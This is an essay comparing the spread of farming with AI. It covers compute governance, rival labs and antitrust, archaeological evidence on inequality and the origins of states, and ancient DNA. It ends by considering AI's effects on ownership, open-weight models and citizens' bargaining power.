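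Farmers could carry seed anywhere in a bag, and no authority could have tracked it. Advanced AI depends on equipment that is much easier to find. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can detect large computing facilities, measure their capacity and deny people access to chips. A few companies dominate the design and manufacture of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

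American export controls are a partial test of this leverage. The Business Times (2026) reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The article relies on unnamed sources, and a company has reasons to exaggerate such harm. A doubled gap would still delay Moonshot's releases substantially, but it would not stop them.

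A published model is more like seed. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run it, and no government can reliably recall every copy. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Governments could therefore slow the training of larger models more easily than withdraw the ones people already use.

People today can also see more of what may be coming. The first cultivators had no earlier case to learn from, and the main consequences came long after their deaths. But foresight would not have saved a band of foragers whose neighbours farmed, because it helps only people who can act on it together. The developers of the most capable models are few enough to meet in one room, while Neolithic bands never were.

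### Whether rivals can agree to slow down

Events in 2026 showed how hard such a meeting can be. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers treat the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI as an unlawful agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption.

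The suit shows that rivals who try to slow down together risk a legal challenge. Its allegation that the companies had agreed to do so is unproven, and several leaders can want a slowdown without arranging one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance might be enough for talks about safety tests. An agreement to delay products would be much harder to defend because it would look like an ordinary cartel.

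Legislation would avoid that problem, because a legal limit binds every company at once. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but Congress has not passed it. Even if it did, countries would still compete. President Trump said in November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Foragers with farming neighbours faced the same difficulty, although two governments can negotiate and inspect each other's data centres.

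Rivals have managed narrower restraint. In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after their models found weaknesses in existing methods. The companies replied in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against misuse, but they announced no pause. Each company loses little by withholding a dangerous result if the other does the same, but either could lose its lead by pausing research.

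## How inequality and states followed farming

Farmers who depended on their fields were easier to tax and command than foragers who could move on, but chiefs and kings seem to have followed farming more slowly than the popular account suggests. Archaeologists who tested that account on the remains of some 47,000 houses found that most farming villages seem to have stayed about as equal as the settlements before them for a thousand years or more. States took longer still to appear, about three thousand years on average.

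### Measuring inequality from houses

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 (all have the same) to 1 (one has everything). Early farmers left no accounts of what they owned, so archaeologists usually compute it from the floor area of their houses. A household needs labour and materials to build a large house, and its descendants may go on living there. As Crema, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology*, define it, the coefficient is the average difference in size between two houses, divided by twice the average size:

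*G* = (average of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all pairs) / (2 × average of *x*)

Suppose a village has four houses of 40 square metres and one of 90. The average size is 50. Of the ten possible pairs of houses, six have no difference in size and four differ by 50, so the average difference is 20. The Gini coefficient is that difference divided by twice the average size, or 20/100 = 0.2. If the four small houses measured 30 square metres and the large one 130, it would be 0.4.

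An inequality score for one village doesn't measure inequality between villages. If every house in one village measures 40 square metres and every house in its neighbour measures 120, each village scores 0, but the two together score about 0.25. Crema and colleagues found that in 42 of the 58 regional groups they studied, inequality across the whole region exceeded the average for single sites by more than chance would explain.

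Floor area is also a rough guide to wealth. A family with a large herd may live in an ordinary house, and archaeologists rarely recognise the quarters of enslaved people. House sizes cannot show who gave orders or how a household divided food among its members. Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) expect their figures in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* to understate differences in wealth. However, excavators' preference for large houses and sites may bias the figures upward.

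### The first two thousand years

*100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) compared settlements from the 2,000 years before crops became common with settlements from the 2,000 years after. It covered nine regions and used only sites with at least five houses from about the same time. The median Gini coefficients were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, both before and after. The paper repeated the comparison for herding and for using animals to pull ploughs and carts. In every region and for all three innovations, the 90 per cent range of plausible changes in inequality included zero.

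That result is more informative in some regions than in others. The Andes had few sites, so the study could have missed a large change there. Western Asia and Cyprus had many, and the estimated change after crops became common was close to zero. There are weak signs that inequality rose after crops became common, especially in the Americas, and fell after herding and animal traction did. Kerig and colleagues suggest that innovation may have tended to spread wealth more evenly, but the evidence supports little more than the absence of a large rise in inequality.

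Mobile foragers hardly appear in this comparison, because a site needs five measurable houses to count, and almost none of the European sites date from before farming. The study therefore compares settled people with each other, and would miss any inequality that began when foragers settled down. Dow and Reed (2023), in *The economics of early inequality*, argue that inequality did begin then. In their account, once foragers had settled, and before anyone farmed, groups that held good locations started to keep outsiders away. Some settled foragers were also unequal among themselves. House sizes in fishing villages on the north-west coast of North America give coefficients of up to 0.38.

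A longer record comes from the Carpathian Basin, the large plain around the middle Danube. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* (Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues, 2025) compiles data from 110 sites dating from about 6000 to 1000 BCE, from the first farmers to the late Bronze Age. The average coefficient for houses was 0.210 in the earlier part and 0.202 in the later part. Objects in graves give much higher figures, as they usually do, but their average also barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.75. Two small villages reached about 0.6 for houses after 4500 BCE, but neither began a lasting trend.

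The evidence for equality is good for the Neolithic villages but much weaker for the Bronze Age. Only 68 of the 110 sites had enough measurable houses, and of those, 51 are Neolithic and 11 date from the Bronze Age. Towards the end of the period, people lived in dwellings that left little trace, but they also dug enormous enclosures, the largest of which covers 1,722 hectares. Some archaeologists think an elite directed this work.

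*But some were more equal than others* (Twiss, Bogaard and colleagues, 2024) compares houses in the Anatolian town of Çatalhöyük by their stores, tools, ornaments and burials as well as their size. Households had similar access to staple foods but less equal access to goods they could live without. Differences in income were largest in the middle of the town's history, and the residents may have reduced them on purpose. The researchers found no sign that inequality became permanent.

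### When inequality grew

Kohler and colleagues tracked the same measure over a much longer period at 1,173 sites around the world. They dated each site by the number of years since crops became common in its area.

| Years since crops became common | Sites | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or without it | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0–1,500 | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500–3,000 | 335 | 0.33 |
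| 3,000–4,500 | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 | 103 | 0.37 |

These figures agree with those of Kerig and colleagues, who used the same database but stopped at 2,000 years, soon after the main rise begins. But the table does not follow any one place over time. Central Mexico supplies about a third of the sites in the third row, and Britain about two-thirds of those in the fourth. The Carpathian Basin, which researchers could follow as a single region, showed no comparable rise.

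Small independent farming villages had a Gini coefficient of about 0.25, however long their inhabitants had farmed. Inequality grew where settlements formed a hierarchy, with villages around a town and towns around a city. Settlements at the top had coefficients about 0.1 higher on average than those at the bottom. Some households in the top settlements may have profited from trade and specialised work, and others from taxes or tribute. It is uncertain whether hierarchy or inequality came first, because rich families may also have helped to build the hierarchy.

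Inequality seems to have depended more on politics than on output. Chelazzi and Lawrence (2026), in *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia*, measured 1,852 buildings from 80 sites. Larger settlements were more unequal only in politically complex systems, and mainly at the major centres. Settlements that were unusually productive for their size, judging by their houses, were no more unequal than others.

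Scarce land is the other main factor. Where villagers grow their food in gardens worked by hand, a family's harvest depends on how many people it can put to work. Extra land is of little use without people to hoe it, and parents cannot leave their own labour to their children. A team of oxen lets one farmer work far more land, so the village begins to run short of land instead of labour. Families can pass fields and oxen to their children, and those who inherit neither have to borrow or work for others. In the Americas, where farmers had no plough animals, terraces and irrigation could have a similar effect.

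Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, sorted sites by whether labour or land was scarce, using evidence such as plant remains, animal bones, irrigation works and written records. The average coefficient was 0.239 at the 734 sites where labour was scarce and 0.394 at the 442 where land was scarce. In the worked example above, these correspond roughly to largest houses of 90 and 130 square metres.

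Ploughing alone did not produce this gap. Farmers in the Carpathian Basin probably used ploughs in the third and second millennia BCE, but they rarely ran short of land. Kohler and colleagues' worldwide analysis found no consistent effect of ploughing after accounting for land scarcity and settlement hierarchy. All their factors together explain about a third of the variation between sites, leaving much to local history. Farming made lasting inequality possible, and the population growth that followed made it more likely by making land scarce.

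### How villagers limited inequality

A levelling mechanism is a practice or institution that keeps differences in wealth or power from building up. Kerig and colleagues describe an example from New Guinea, where ambitious leaders known as big men collected pigs and shell valuables and then gave them away at public displays. They gained prestige but kept little of the wealth. The average coefficient for houses in six New Guinea communities was 0.25, so an archaeologist who measured only the houses would not know these leaders existed.

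In the Carpathian Basin, people buried valuables with the dead, which kept heirs from accumulating them. They also put spare labour into shared works. At Polgár-Csőszhalom, a village of about 4800 BCE, they dug some 29,000 cubic metres of ditches, in a period when such ditches far exceeded what defence required. People could also leave. Settlements lasted about 400 years on average in the earlier part of the record but 214 in the later part, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that villagers were walking away from would-be rulers.

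This last suggestion is plausible but hard to prove, since people also abandon villages when soils fail or they turn to herding. Equality in general also has more than one possible explanation. If early crops left little surplus, nobody could have grown rich, and villagers would have needed no special customs to prevent it. Kohler and colleagues consider this a serious alternative. Çatalhöyük is better evidence for levelling than a village that was always equal, because inequality there grew and then shrank.

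Sharing customs work best among people who know one another. In a village of 100 people, everyone will criticise a family that refuses to share. Kohler and colleagues infer that sharing weakened as people moved to larger settlements, where fewer of them knew one another. A family with a good harvest could then grow richer still by lending to its neighbours and taking their land if they failed to repay. Scarce land made it harder for those neighbours to start again elsewhere.

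### From farms to states

*Transition to agriculture and first state presence* (Borcan, Olsson and Putterman, 2021) measured how long states took to follow farming in the territories of 159 modern countries. It defines a full state as a large polity that has specialised officials and soldiers and claims the sole right to use force. States that arose with no neighbouring state to copy appeared on average about 3,400 years after people there had come to rely on farming. Where outsiders imposed the first state, the average lag was about 2,700 years.

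Borcan and colleagues found that, outside the places where states first arose, a region that began farming 1,000 years earlier than another had a state only 317 to 430 years earlier. Regions that adopted farming later waited less time for a state, probably because they could imitate existing states or because those states conquered them. They also found that social classes often appeared after farming but before the state. The dates are approximate because the study uses modern borders, so farming in one valley counts for a whole country.

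The traditional explanation for states, which goes back to Adam Smith and earlier writers, is that farmers produced more than they ate, and the surplus supported rulers, soldiers and officials. Mayshar, Moav and colleagues (2019) object in *The Origin of the State* that, by Malthus's argument, extra food should have led to more people instead of a lasting surplus. They add that some highly productive farming regions had no complex states until recent centuries.

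People in many of those regions lived on roots and tubers. Mayshar and colleagues therefore emphasise appropriability, meaning how easily others can see, store, carry off or tax what someone produces. They quote the political scientist James Scott: "History records no cassava states." Cassava growers can leave the roots in the ground and dig them up as needed, and once dug up, the roots are heavy with water and soon rot. Wheat ripens all at once, and a family has to store enough to last until the next harvest, so a tax collector knows when to come and can cart the grain away.

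In their model, farmers choose between the two kinds of crop, and rulers can tax only cereals. Suppose a field yields either 100 baskets of wheat or tubers worth 80 baskets of wheat. Farmers will grow wheat if the tax is below 20 baskets and tubers if it is higher. If the tubers were worth 95 baskets, the tax could not exceed 5, which might not pay for the soldiers and collectors a state needs. Whether a state can form therefore depends on how much more cereals yield than tubers, so rich soil that suits both equally does not help a ruler.

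To test this, Mayshar and colleagues used records of more than 1,200 preindustrial societies. Rulers may have made people grow cereals, so the researchers used a measure that rulers could not choose, which was how well the local land suits cereals compared with roots. Societies that grew cereals tended to have more levels of hierarchy, while those that grew roots had about as little hierarchy as those that did not farm. More productive land had no clear effect. The researchers also looked at the exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World after Columbus, which changed which crops grew best in many countries. Hierarchy tended to increase where cereals gained an advantage over roots, but not where land simply became more productive.

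These tests support a link between cereals and hierarchy better than they support taxation as the reason for it. Cereals may also have led to hierarchy because shared granaries needed managers, for example, or because grain is easier to trade. But early rulers clearly cared about taxing the harvest. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022) describes how rulers in early China forced rice growers to irrigate at the same time, which gave every field the same growing season, and mentions a harvest tax of 11 per cent.

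Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and used a statistical model to estimate which traits developed first along its branches. Grain growing most likely came before states, and it predicted later taxation. Intensive farming was as likely to be a result of states as a cause, which is a problem for the surplus theory. Writing arose more often in societies that already raised taxes, perhaps as a way to record them. Opie and Atkinson warn that some samples are small and that the results depend on the model's assumptions.

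A different kind of data supports war as an explanation. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) used a database of 373 societies over nearly 10,000 years to test which of 17 factors best predicted a society's size and complexity a century later. The best predictor was the spread of iron weapons and cavalry, followed by other military technology and by how productive and how old local farming was. Reliance on grain did not help predict complexity.

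This conflicts with the grain theory less than it seems to. Iron weapons and cavalry spread in the first millennium BCE, more than 2,000 years after the first state arose in Mesopotamia, so they cannot explain why that state began. Turchin and colleagues have better evidence about why some states grew so large than about why states began. Classifying crops only as grains or roots also doesn't measure how much better one grew than the other, which is what matters in the model of Mayshar and colleagues.

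Another theory concerns the exit option, the ability to leave a group or ruler and live acceptably elsewhere. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in 1970 that states arose where groups fought over scarce farmland and the losers had nowhere better to go. *The Origins of States*, a blog post, summarises a test by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who compared how productive each place was with the land around it. The gap is large in the Nile valley, which has desert on both sides, and small in the American Midwest. States were much more likely to arise where the gap was large. On the Kachi Plain in Pakistan, trade, irrigation and organised conflict soon followed farming. In the middle Ganges valley, where people could move away more easily, these developments took another 3,000 years.

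People who could not leave may also have had more reason to cooperate. Among societies that had no state yet, 76 per cent of the hemmed-in ones had shared works such as irrigation systems and food stores, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Roughly one society in five had hereditary rank in both groups, so being unable to leave does not explain every kind of hierarchy. The post suggests that the link between grain and states may be due to geography, since the places people could not leave also had more food stores. None of the work it describes has yet tested the two explanations against each other.

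In Egypt, both the crop and the land may have helped rulers tax farmers. Farmers along the Nile grew grain that officials could collect, and they had little hope of growing it anywhere else. Mayoral and Olsson (2024), in *Floods, droughts, and environmental circumscription in early state development*, propose that Egypt's rulers could impose heavy taxes when the banks of the Nile were much more productive than the land beyond.

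### The same conditions in AI

Early farming villages stayed equal for a long time, while land was plentiful and families had little to pass on. That is little reassurance about AI, which is spreading through countries that already have large companies and inherited fortunes, and whose most important equipment has had owners from the start. AI has no equivalent of the centuries in which a growing population slowly filled the land. The conditions that later favoured inequality and states are a more useful comparison, and AI meets some of them better than others.

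Governments can find and tax much of what AI earns. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a granary, and the companies that sell AI services keep accounts, although they can move profits abroad, whereas farmers could not move their fields. A published, or open-weight, model is harder to tax, like cassava. If someone runs it on their own computer, there is no sale to tax and no record for an official to inspect.

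However, high appropriability need not increase inequality. Early rulers took grain from many farmers and gave it to a small elite. A government could instead tax a few AI companies and share the proceeds widely. Inequality is more likely to grow if the same people own the companies and control the government, or if officials seize the data centres for their own use.

The closest parallel with farming is the shift from scarce labour to scarce property. An ox team allowed one farmer to do the work of many, and AI agents could do the same for an office worker. Income would then depend less on people's own effort and more on who owned the machines. Bogaard and colleagues treat draught animals, like land, as wealth that owners can pass on, and computing power would also qualify. Ownership could therefore drive inequality in much the same way under AI, but their coefficients of 0.239 and 0.394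 can't be used as forecasts because they come from house sizes in societies without pensions or income tax.

Few organisations can pay for the largest data centres, so ownership of computing power is already concentrated, as is the production of advanced chips. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest data centre operating in September 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. The size of one site does not show how the world's computing power is divided, and customers can rent computing power instead of owning it. But owners can decide whom to serve and at what price, much as landlords could.

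Computing power is a less secure source of wealth than land. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, while the supply of good farmland grew slowly if at all. A family could live off the same fields for centuries, but chips lose value as better ones appear, so the owner of a data centre has to keep buying new equipment to stay ahead. This favours companies that can raise a lot of money, though newcomers also get a chance whenever the old equipment becomes obsolete.

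A firm that dislikes its AI supplier's prices can switch to an open-weight model with a small loss of quality. The best open-weight models were only some months behind the strongest closed models in late 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the group in early December. Like the farmer's tubers, this alternative limits what the supplier can charge even if few customers use it. The limit depends on developers continuing to publish their models, and a lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. Firms that switch still need computing power, so the owners of data centres keep their advantage even if the developers of closed models lose theirs.

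Switching suppliers also gives people much less freedom than villagers in the Carpathian Basin had. Those villagers could found a new village and live much as before. Workers cannot leave an economy in which AI has taken over their occupation, and citizens whose government uses AI for surveillance can escape only by emigrating, if another country will accept them.

The last condition is whether rulers need the people they rule. Early rulers depended on farmers for soldiers as well as grain, which gave common people some leverage. Kohler and colleagues found that inequality was lower where people smelted iron. One explanation they mention is that cheap iron weapons allowed far more people to fight, so rulers had to treat them better. Another is that iron tools helped ordinary farmers produce more. If the military explanation is right, a technology that made ordinary people less useful to their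 rulers could increase inequality.

### Citizens' bargaining power

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could cause such a loss of leverage. For example, a ruler who wants to break up a protest now needs willing police officers. If AI systems could replace them, their refusal would no longer matter. By late 2026 this was still a distant prospect, since no government could have managed without its staff.

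The main reply is that modern societies have levelling mechanisms that early farmers lacked. Gift-giving and public disapproval worked in villages but weakened as settlements grew. Elections, courts and progressive taxes already operate among millions of strangers. A vote does not depend on how much the voter produces. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them. This is evidence that people can keep political influence after employers stop needing them, although pensioners have the support of working relatives and of everyone who expects to grow old.

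Archaeological evidence offers the reply some support. Several ancient cities, including Athens, Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley, were less unequal than most other places where land was scarce. Bogaard and colleagues link all three to collective government, in which power was spread among many people. In Europe, South America and much of Asia, land-scarce sites with collective government were less unequal than those under autocratic rule. The pattern did not hold in North America or Mesoamerica, and there was no effect worldwide. Archaeologists also must infer how a city without readable records was governed, so the link is suggestive at best.

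Even a firm link would not settle the main disagreement. Athens needed its citizens to row its warships, and every other government in the archaeological record also depended on human labour, so their history cannot show whether collective institutions survive once that dependence ends. People who trust existing democracies expect laws and habits to hold, because voters would notice the change and could still remove a government that ignored them. Those who fear disempowerment think such laws lasted partly because governments had much to lose by breaking them, and that AI would leave them with less to lose. The first evidence could come from countries where AI replaces a large share of paid work, if their governments have to choose between taxing AI's owners and cutting support for people who no longer pay much tax.

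## Which populations and regions gained

Farming created winners and losers among peoples and regions as well as within villages, and some early winners later lost their advantage. In much of northern Europe, farmers replaced the foragers, and herders from the east later replaced the farmers. The countries where western farming began are now poorer, on average, than those it reached last.

### Lineages that spread and lost ground

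As measured by ancient DNA, a lineage gains if its share of later people's ancestry grows. The early farmers of Anatolia did extremely well by this measure. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70 to 100 per cent of ancestry in Europe changed as these farmers' descendants spread between 6500 and 4000 BCE.

This expansion had a clear eastern limit. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) compared the genomes of more than 1,600 ancient people. Farmers replaced foragers almost completely in many areas west of a line from the Baltic to the Black Sea, while ancestry east of it hardly changed in the same period.

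About 5,000 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea began to move west, and within 1,000 years their ancestry had reached most of Europe. The Corded Ware culture spread with them, and its people got about 75 per cent of their ancestry from the steppe and 25 per cent from earlier farmers, according to *Estimating effective population size trajectories from time-series identity-by-descent segments*. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* reports that in Denmark, where farming had arrived late, the steppe migration brought the second near-complete change of population in 1,000 years. People of the later Bell Beaker culture, who also had mostly steppe ancestry, then spread to Britain.

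| Place | Newcomers | Date (BCE) | Change in local ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of Europe | Farmers of Anatolian descent | 6500–4000 | 70–100% |
| Britain | Farmers from the continent | About 4000 | Close to 100% |
| Lower Rhine and Meuse | Bell Beaker people | After 2500 | 82–87% |
| Britain | Bell Beaker people | After 2500 | 90–100% |

Some Anatolian ancestry remained in Britain after the change shown in the last row. *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* reports that the newcomers in south-west England carried about 20 per cent Neolithic farmer ancestry. Most of it probably came with them from the continent. The farmers who began Stonehenge left few descendants, but their distant relatives across the Channel left many. The change did not displace farming, because the steppe peoples also lived off domesticated animals.

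Europeans today have 10 to 15 per cent forager ancestry, according to figures LaPolice and colleagues cite, but the share varies by region. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* finds that ancestry from western Europe's foragers is highest in the Baltic states, Belarus, Poland and Russia, and ancestry from Anatolian farmers is highest around the Mediterranean.

Foragers account for 10 to 15 per cent of the ancestry of Europe's roughly 750 million people, which is equivalent to 75 to 110 million people. Even at one forager per square kilometre, a very generous limit, the whole continent would have held only about 10 million before farming. The foragers' lineage therefore lost most of its share of the population, but many more copies of it exist now than at any time before farming. This growth did not benefit the bands that lost their hunting grounds.

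Foragers kept a much larger share of the ancestry in the wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse. Olalde and colleagues studied 112 people who lived there between 8500 and 1700 BCE, and found that about half of the population's ancestry was still forager some 3,000 years after the forager share had fallen much lower in most of Europe. These people took up some farming but kept hunting and fishing, in a landscape that did not suit the farmers' usual methods. Their descendants later contributed 13 to 18 per cent of the ancestry of the local Bell Beaker people, who were the main source of the population that replaced Britain's farmers.

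### Bantu speakers in Africa

Bantu-speaking peoples began an expansion on a similar scale from western Africa between 6,000 and 4,000 years ago. About 350 million people now speak one of more than 500 Bantu languages, across some 9 million square kilometres. In *The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa*, Fortes-Lima, Burgarella and colleagues (2023) tested the DNA of 1,526 Bantu speakers from 147 populations to find out how they spread.

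Genetic diversity among Bantu-speaking peoples falls with distance from western Africa. Repeated migration by small groups would produce this pattern, because each group carries only part of its parent population's diversity. If the languages had spread mainly because local people learned them, diversity would not fall this way. The migrants crossed rainforest, savanna and dry country, although most farming expansions stayed within similar climates.

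The amount of local ancestry that survived varies greatly by region. Tallman, Sungo and colleagues (2023), in *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals*, estimate that Bantu-speaker ancestry is 99 per cent among the people they sampled in Cabinda, in northern Angola, and 97 per cent among those in Maputo, the capital of Mozambique. In Namibia, Botswana and South Africa, Bantu-speaking migrants mixed much more with the people already there. *BaTwa populations from Zambia retain ancestry of past hunter-gatherer groups* describes incoming Bantu speakers as having replaced, dispersed or assimilated foragers in many places, while some groups, such as the Hadza of eastern Africa, remain genetically distinct.

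Farming was probably only part of the cause of the Bantu expansion, especially at first. Changes in habitat may have opened routes through the forest, and much of the movement happened in the Iron Age. The African case still supports the main finding from Europe, that food producers can replace foragers over a huge area mostly by moving and multiplying. It does not support the idea that a second wave always follows, since Bantu speakers are still the majority across most of the southern half of the continent.

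### The advantage of an early start

A region can gain even if the ancestry of its population changes. In his 1997 book *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond argued that Eurasia took an early lead because it had the most plants and animals suitable for domestication. It also stretches from east to west, so crops could spread without adapting to a new climate. Early farming supported specialists, who developed writing, metal tools and states. When Europeans crossed the Atlantic around 1500, they brought such advantages, built up over thousands of years, along with diseases that had come from livestock.

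An early start did tend to bring an early state, as Borcan and colleagues found. Whether it also made countries richer is harder to establish. Olsson and Hibbs (2002), in *Biogeography and Long-Run Economic Development*, turned Diamond's argument into a model. Income stays at subsistence level, *s*, through the whole farming era, while knowledge accumulates. After a fixed number of years, *θ*, a society knows enough to industrialise, and income then grows at a steady rate, *g*. If farming began in year *t* and the present year is *T*, income per person today is

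ln *y* = ln *s* + *g*(*T* − *t* − *θ*)

An earlier start therefore means earlier industry and a higher income now. Taken literally, the formula greatly exaggerates income gaps. A society that began farming 1,000 years before another would also industrialise 1,000 years earlier and, at 1 per cent growth a year, end up about 22,000 times as rich. The richest country in the data was only about 60 times as rich as the poorest. The model goes wrong mainly because it leaves out copying between societies, a simplification that Olsson and Hibbs acknowledge.

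One study of 112 countries tested whether places with better natural conditions for early farming are richer today. It left out countries whose economies depend on oil and similar resources, and also the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where colonists brought farming and technology from Europe. For each region, it counted the wild grasses with heavy seeds and the large mammals that people could have domesticated. These counts alone account for 38 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of income per person in 1997. Moving a country from the worst natural conditions to the best, including climate and the shape of its continent, would raise its predicted income per person from about $1,000 to $8,600.

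This evidence is weaker than a sample of 112 countries would suggest, because every country in a region has the same counts of wild species, leaving only seven different values. Climate, latitude and the shape of the continent also predict income better on their own (49 per cent) than the wild species do. Poor soils and tropical diseases could hold back a country today even if the date of its first harvest made no difference. Olsson and Hibbs found that the species still mattered after they allowed for the quality of government, but that does not remove the overlap with climate.

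The advantage of early farming seems to have followed people more than places. *Post-1500 Population Flows and the Long Run Determinants of Economic Growth* traces where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. Those ancestors' history of farming and statehood predicts a country's income much better than the history of its territory does. Australia is an extreme example, because farming did not arise there independently but most of its population descends from people whose ancestors had farmed for millennia. Settlers may have brought useful skills and institutions, but they also took the land from its inhabitants, and a correlation cannot separate the two effects.

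### The reversal within western Eurasia

Iraq, Syria and Egypt had farms and states long before Denmark or the Netherlands, yet they are much poorer now. Olsson and Paik examined whether this is part of a general pattern in *A Western Reversal Since the Neolithic?* (2020). They used dates from 765 early sites to estimate when farming reached each part of Europe, the Middle East, North Africa and south-west Asia. The average estimates range from 9,743 years ago in Syria to 5,608 years ago in Denmark.

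Across 64 countries in this area, farming that began 1,000 years earlier is associated with about 39 per cent lower income per person in 2005. By that estimate, if farming had reached Italy 8,300 years ago instead of 7,300, Italian income per person would have been $11,826 instead of $19,386. The pattern also appears within Italy, Spain, France and Turkey, but not within Germany, perhaps because it was divided into East and West after the Second World War.

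Worldwide, the relationship is reversed. Across 158 countries, starting to farm 1,000 years earlier is associated with an income about 16 per cent higher. Both results can be true at once. Suppose one country began farming 10,000 years ago and now has an income of $20,000 a head, while a neighbour began 8,000 years ago and has $30,000. In another region, one country began 5,000 years ago and has $3,000, while its neighbour began 3,000 years ago and has $5,000. The later starter is richer within each region, but the region that started earlier is richer overall. Olsson and Paik also found that later starters are richer than their neighbours in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia.

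The reversal took a very long time. In the year 1, western countries that had farmed longer were still more densely populated, the usual sign of success in a Malthusian economy, but by 1500 they were less densely populated. Europe had barely begun to colonise other continents by then, so colonisation cannot have started the reversal, though it may have strengthened it.

Olsson and Paik suggest that early states became very good at extracting taxes, and that their rulers had too much to lose from sharing power. Younger states had weaker rulers, adopted more inclusive institutions and later innovated more. In support, they find that starting to farm 1,000 years earlier is associated with a score 155 points lower on an index of democracy during the twentieth century, on which western countries range from about −605 (Saudi Arabia) to 637 (Switzerland). They also simulate three countries, and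 the latest to start farming ends up the most productive. But they gave that country the highest ceiling on productivity, so the simulation shows only that the theory is consistent.

The correlation holds when Olsson and Paik control for Atlantic trade, the Roman and Ottoman empires, religion and several other factors, mostly one group at a time. The causal explanation is much less certain, because farming spread north-west at a fairly steady pace, and anything else that changes gradually in that direction will also correlate with the date farming arrived. Olsson and Paik call their own results suggestive. I find them convincing as evidence that an early lead did not last, but only mildly persuasive about why.

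### Women, men and inherited rank

Some people within a community fared better under farming than others. Women lost more height than men in parts of Europe, and among the Agta they lose more leisure. Early farming women also bore more children, which exposed them more often to the dangers of childbirth. But no comparable evidence shows that men in general gained.

Ancient DNA offers some evidence of how foragers and farmers mixed. The Y chromosome passes from father to son, and mitochondrial DNA from mother to child. In the early farming period along the lower Rhine and Meuse, all 43 men whom Olalde and colleagues could check had Y chromosomes typical of foragers, but 50 of 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. Women from farming communities had evidently joined the foragers and may have taught them to farm. The DNA cannot show whether these women married by choice or were captured in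 raids.

Rank mattered more once parents could pass on property. If a drought kills half of a family's herd, children who live by herding start adult life with half as many animals, and their own children may too. Children who live by hunting still start with much the same chances as their neighbours. Dow and Reed describe a theory by the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues in which inheritance turns accidents like the drought into lasting inequality. The theory implies that whether a person gained from farming came to depend increasingly on who their parents were. It draws on experts' judgments about 21 recent small-scale societies, so applying it to the Neolithic is an inference.

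### Later generations

People alive today may be the main beneficiaries of the Neolithic transition. Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?*, a reply to Diamond, argues that only farming could support a population dense enough, and with enough people thinking, to eventually escape Malthus's limits. Without farming there would have been no cities, and almost certainly no vaccines or universities. Nobody can test whether farming was the only route, but no foraging society came close to developing modern science.

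Living standards rose lastingly for most people only after industrialisation, some 10,000 years, or about 400 generations, after farming began. If the early farmers of southern Europe went hungry more often than they would have as foragers, it is unclear whether the good health of modern Europeans makes up for it.

One objection is that a benefit compensates for a loss only if the same person receives both. A bank that overcharges one customer does not make up for it by paying another. The philosopher John Rawls similarly objected that utilitarianism ignores the difference between persons by adding up everyone's gains and losses. A utilitarian can reply that only the total matters, and that billions of good lives outweigh the earlier suffering. That may justify calling the outcome good, but it does not show that anyone compensated the farmers who suffered.

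It is also hard to say that farming benefited us. If people had kept foraging, different couples would have met and had different children, so nobody alive today would exist. We are glad to exist, but we are not better off than we would otherwise have been. This problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, makes it equally hard to say that farming harmed people born centuries after it began.

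If AI changes the economy within a few decades, many of the winners would be able to compensate the losers while the losers are still alive, whereas Neolithic villagers could not compensate their ancestors. The promise that AI will eventually make people rich is therefore a poor reason to leave its early losers without help.

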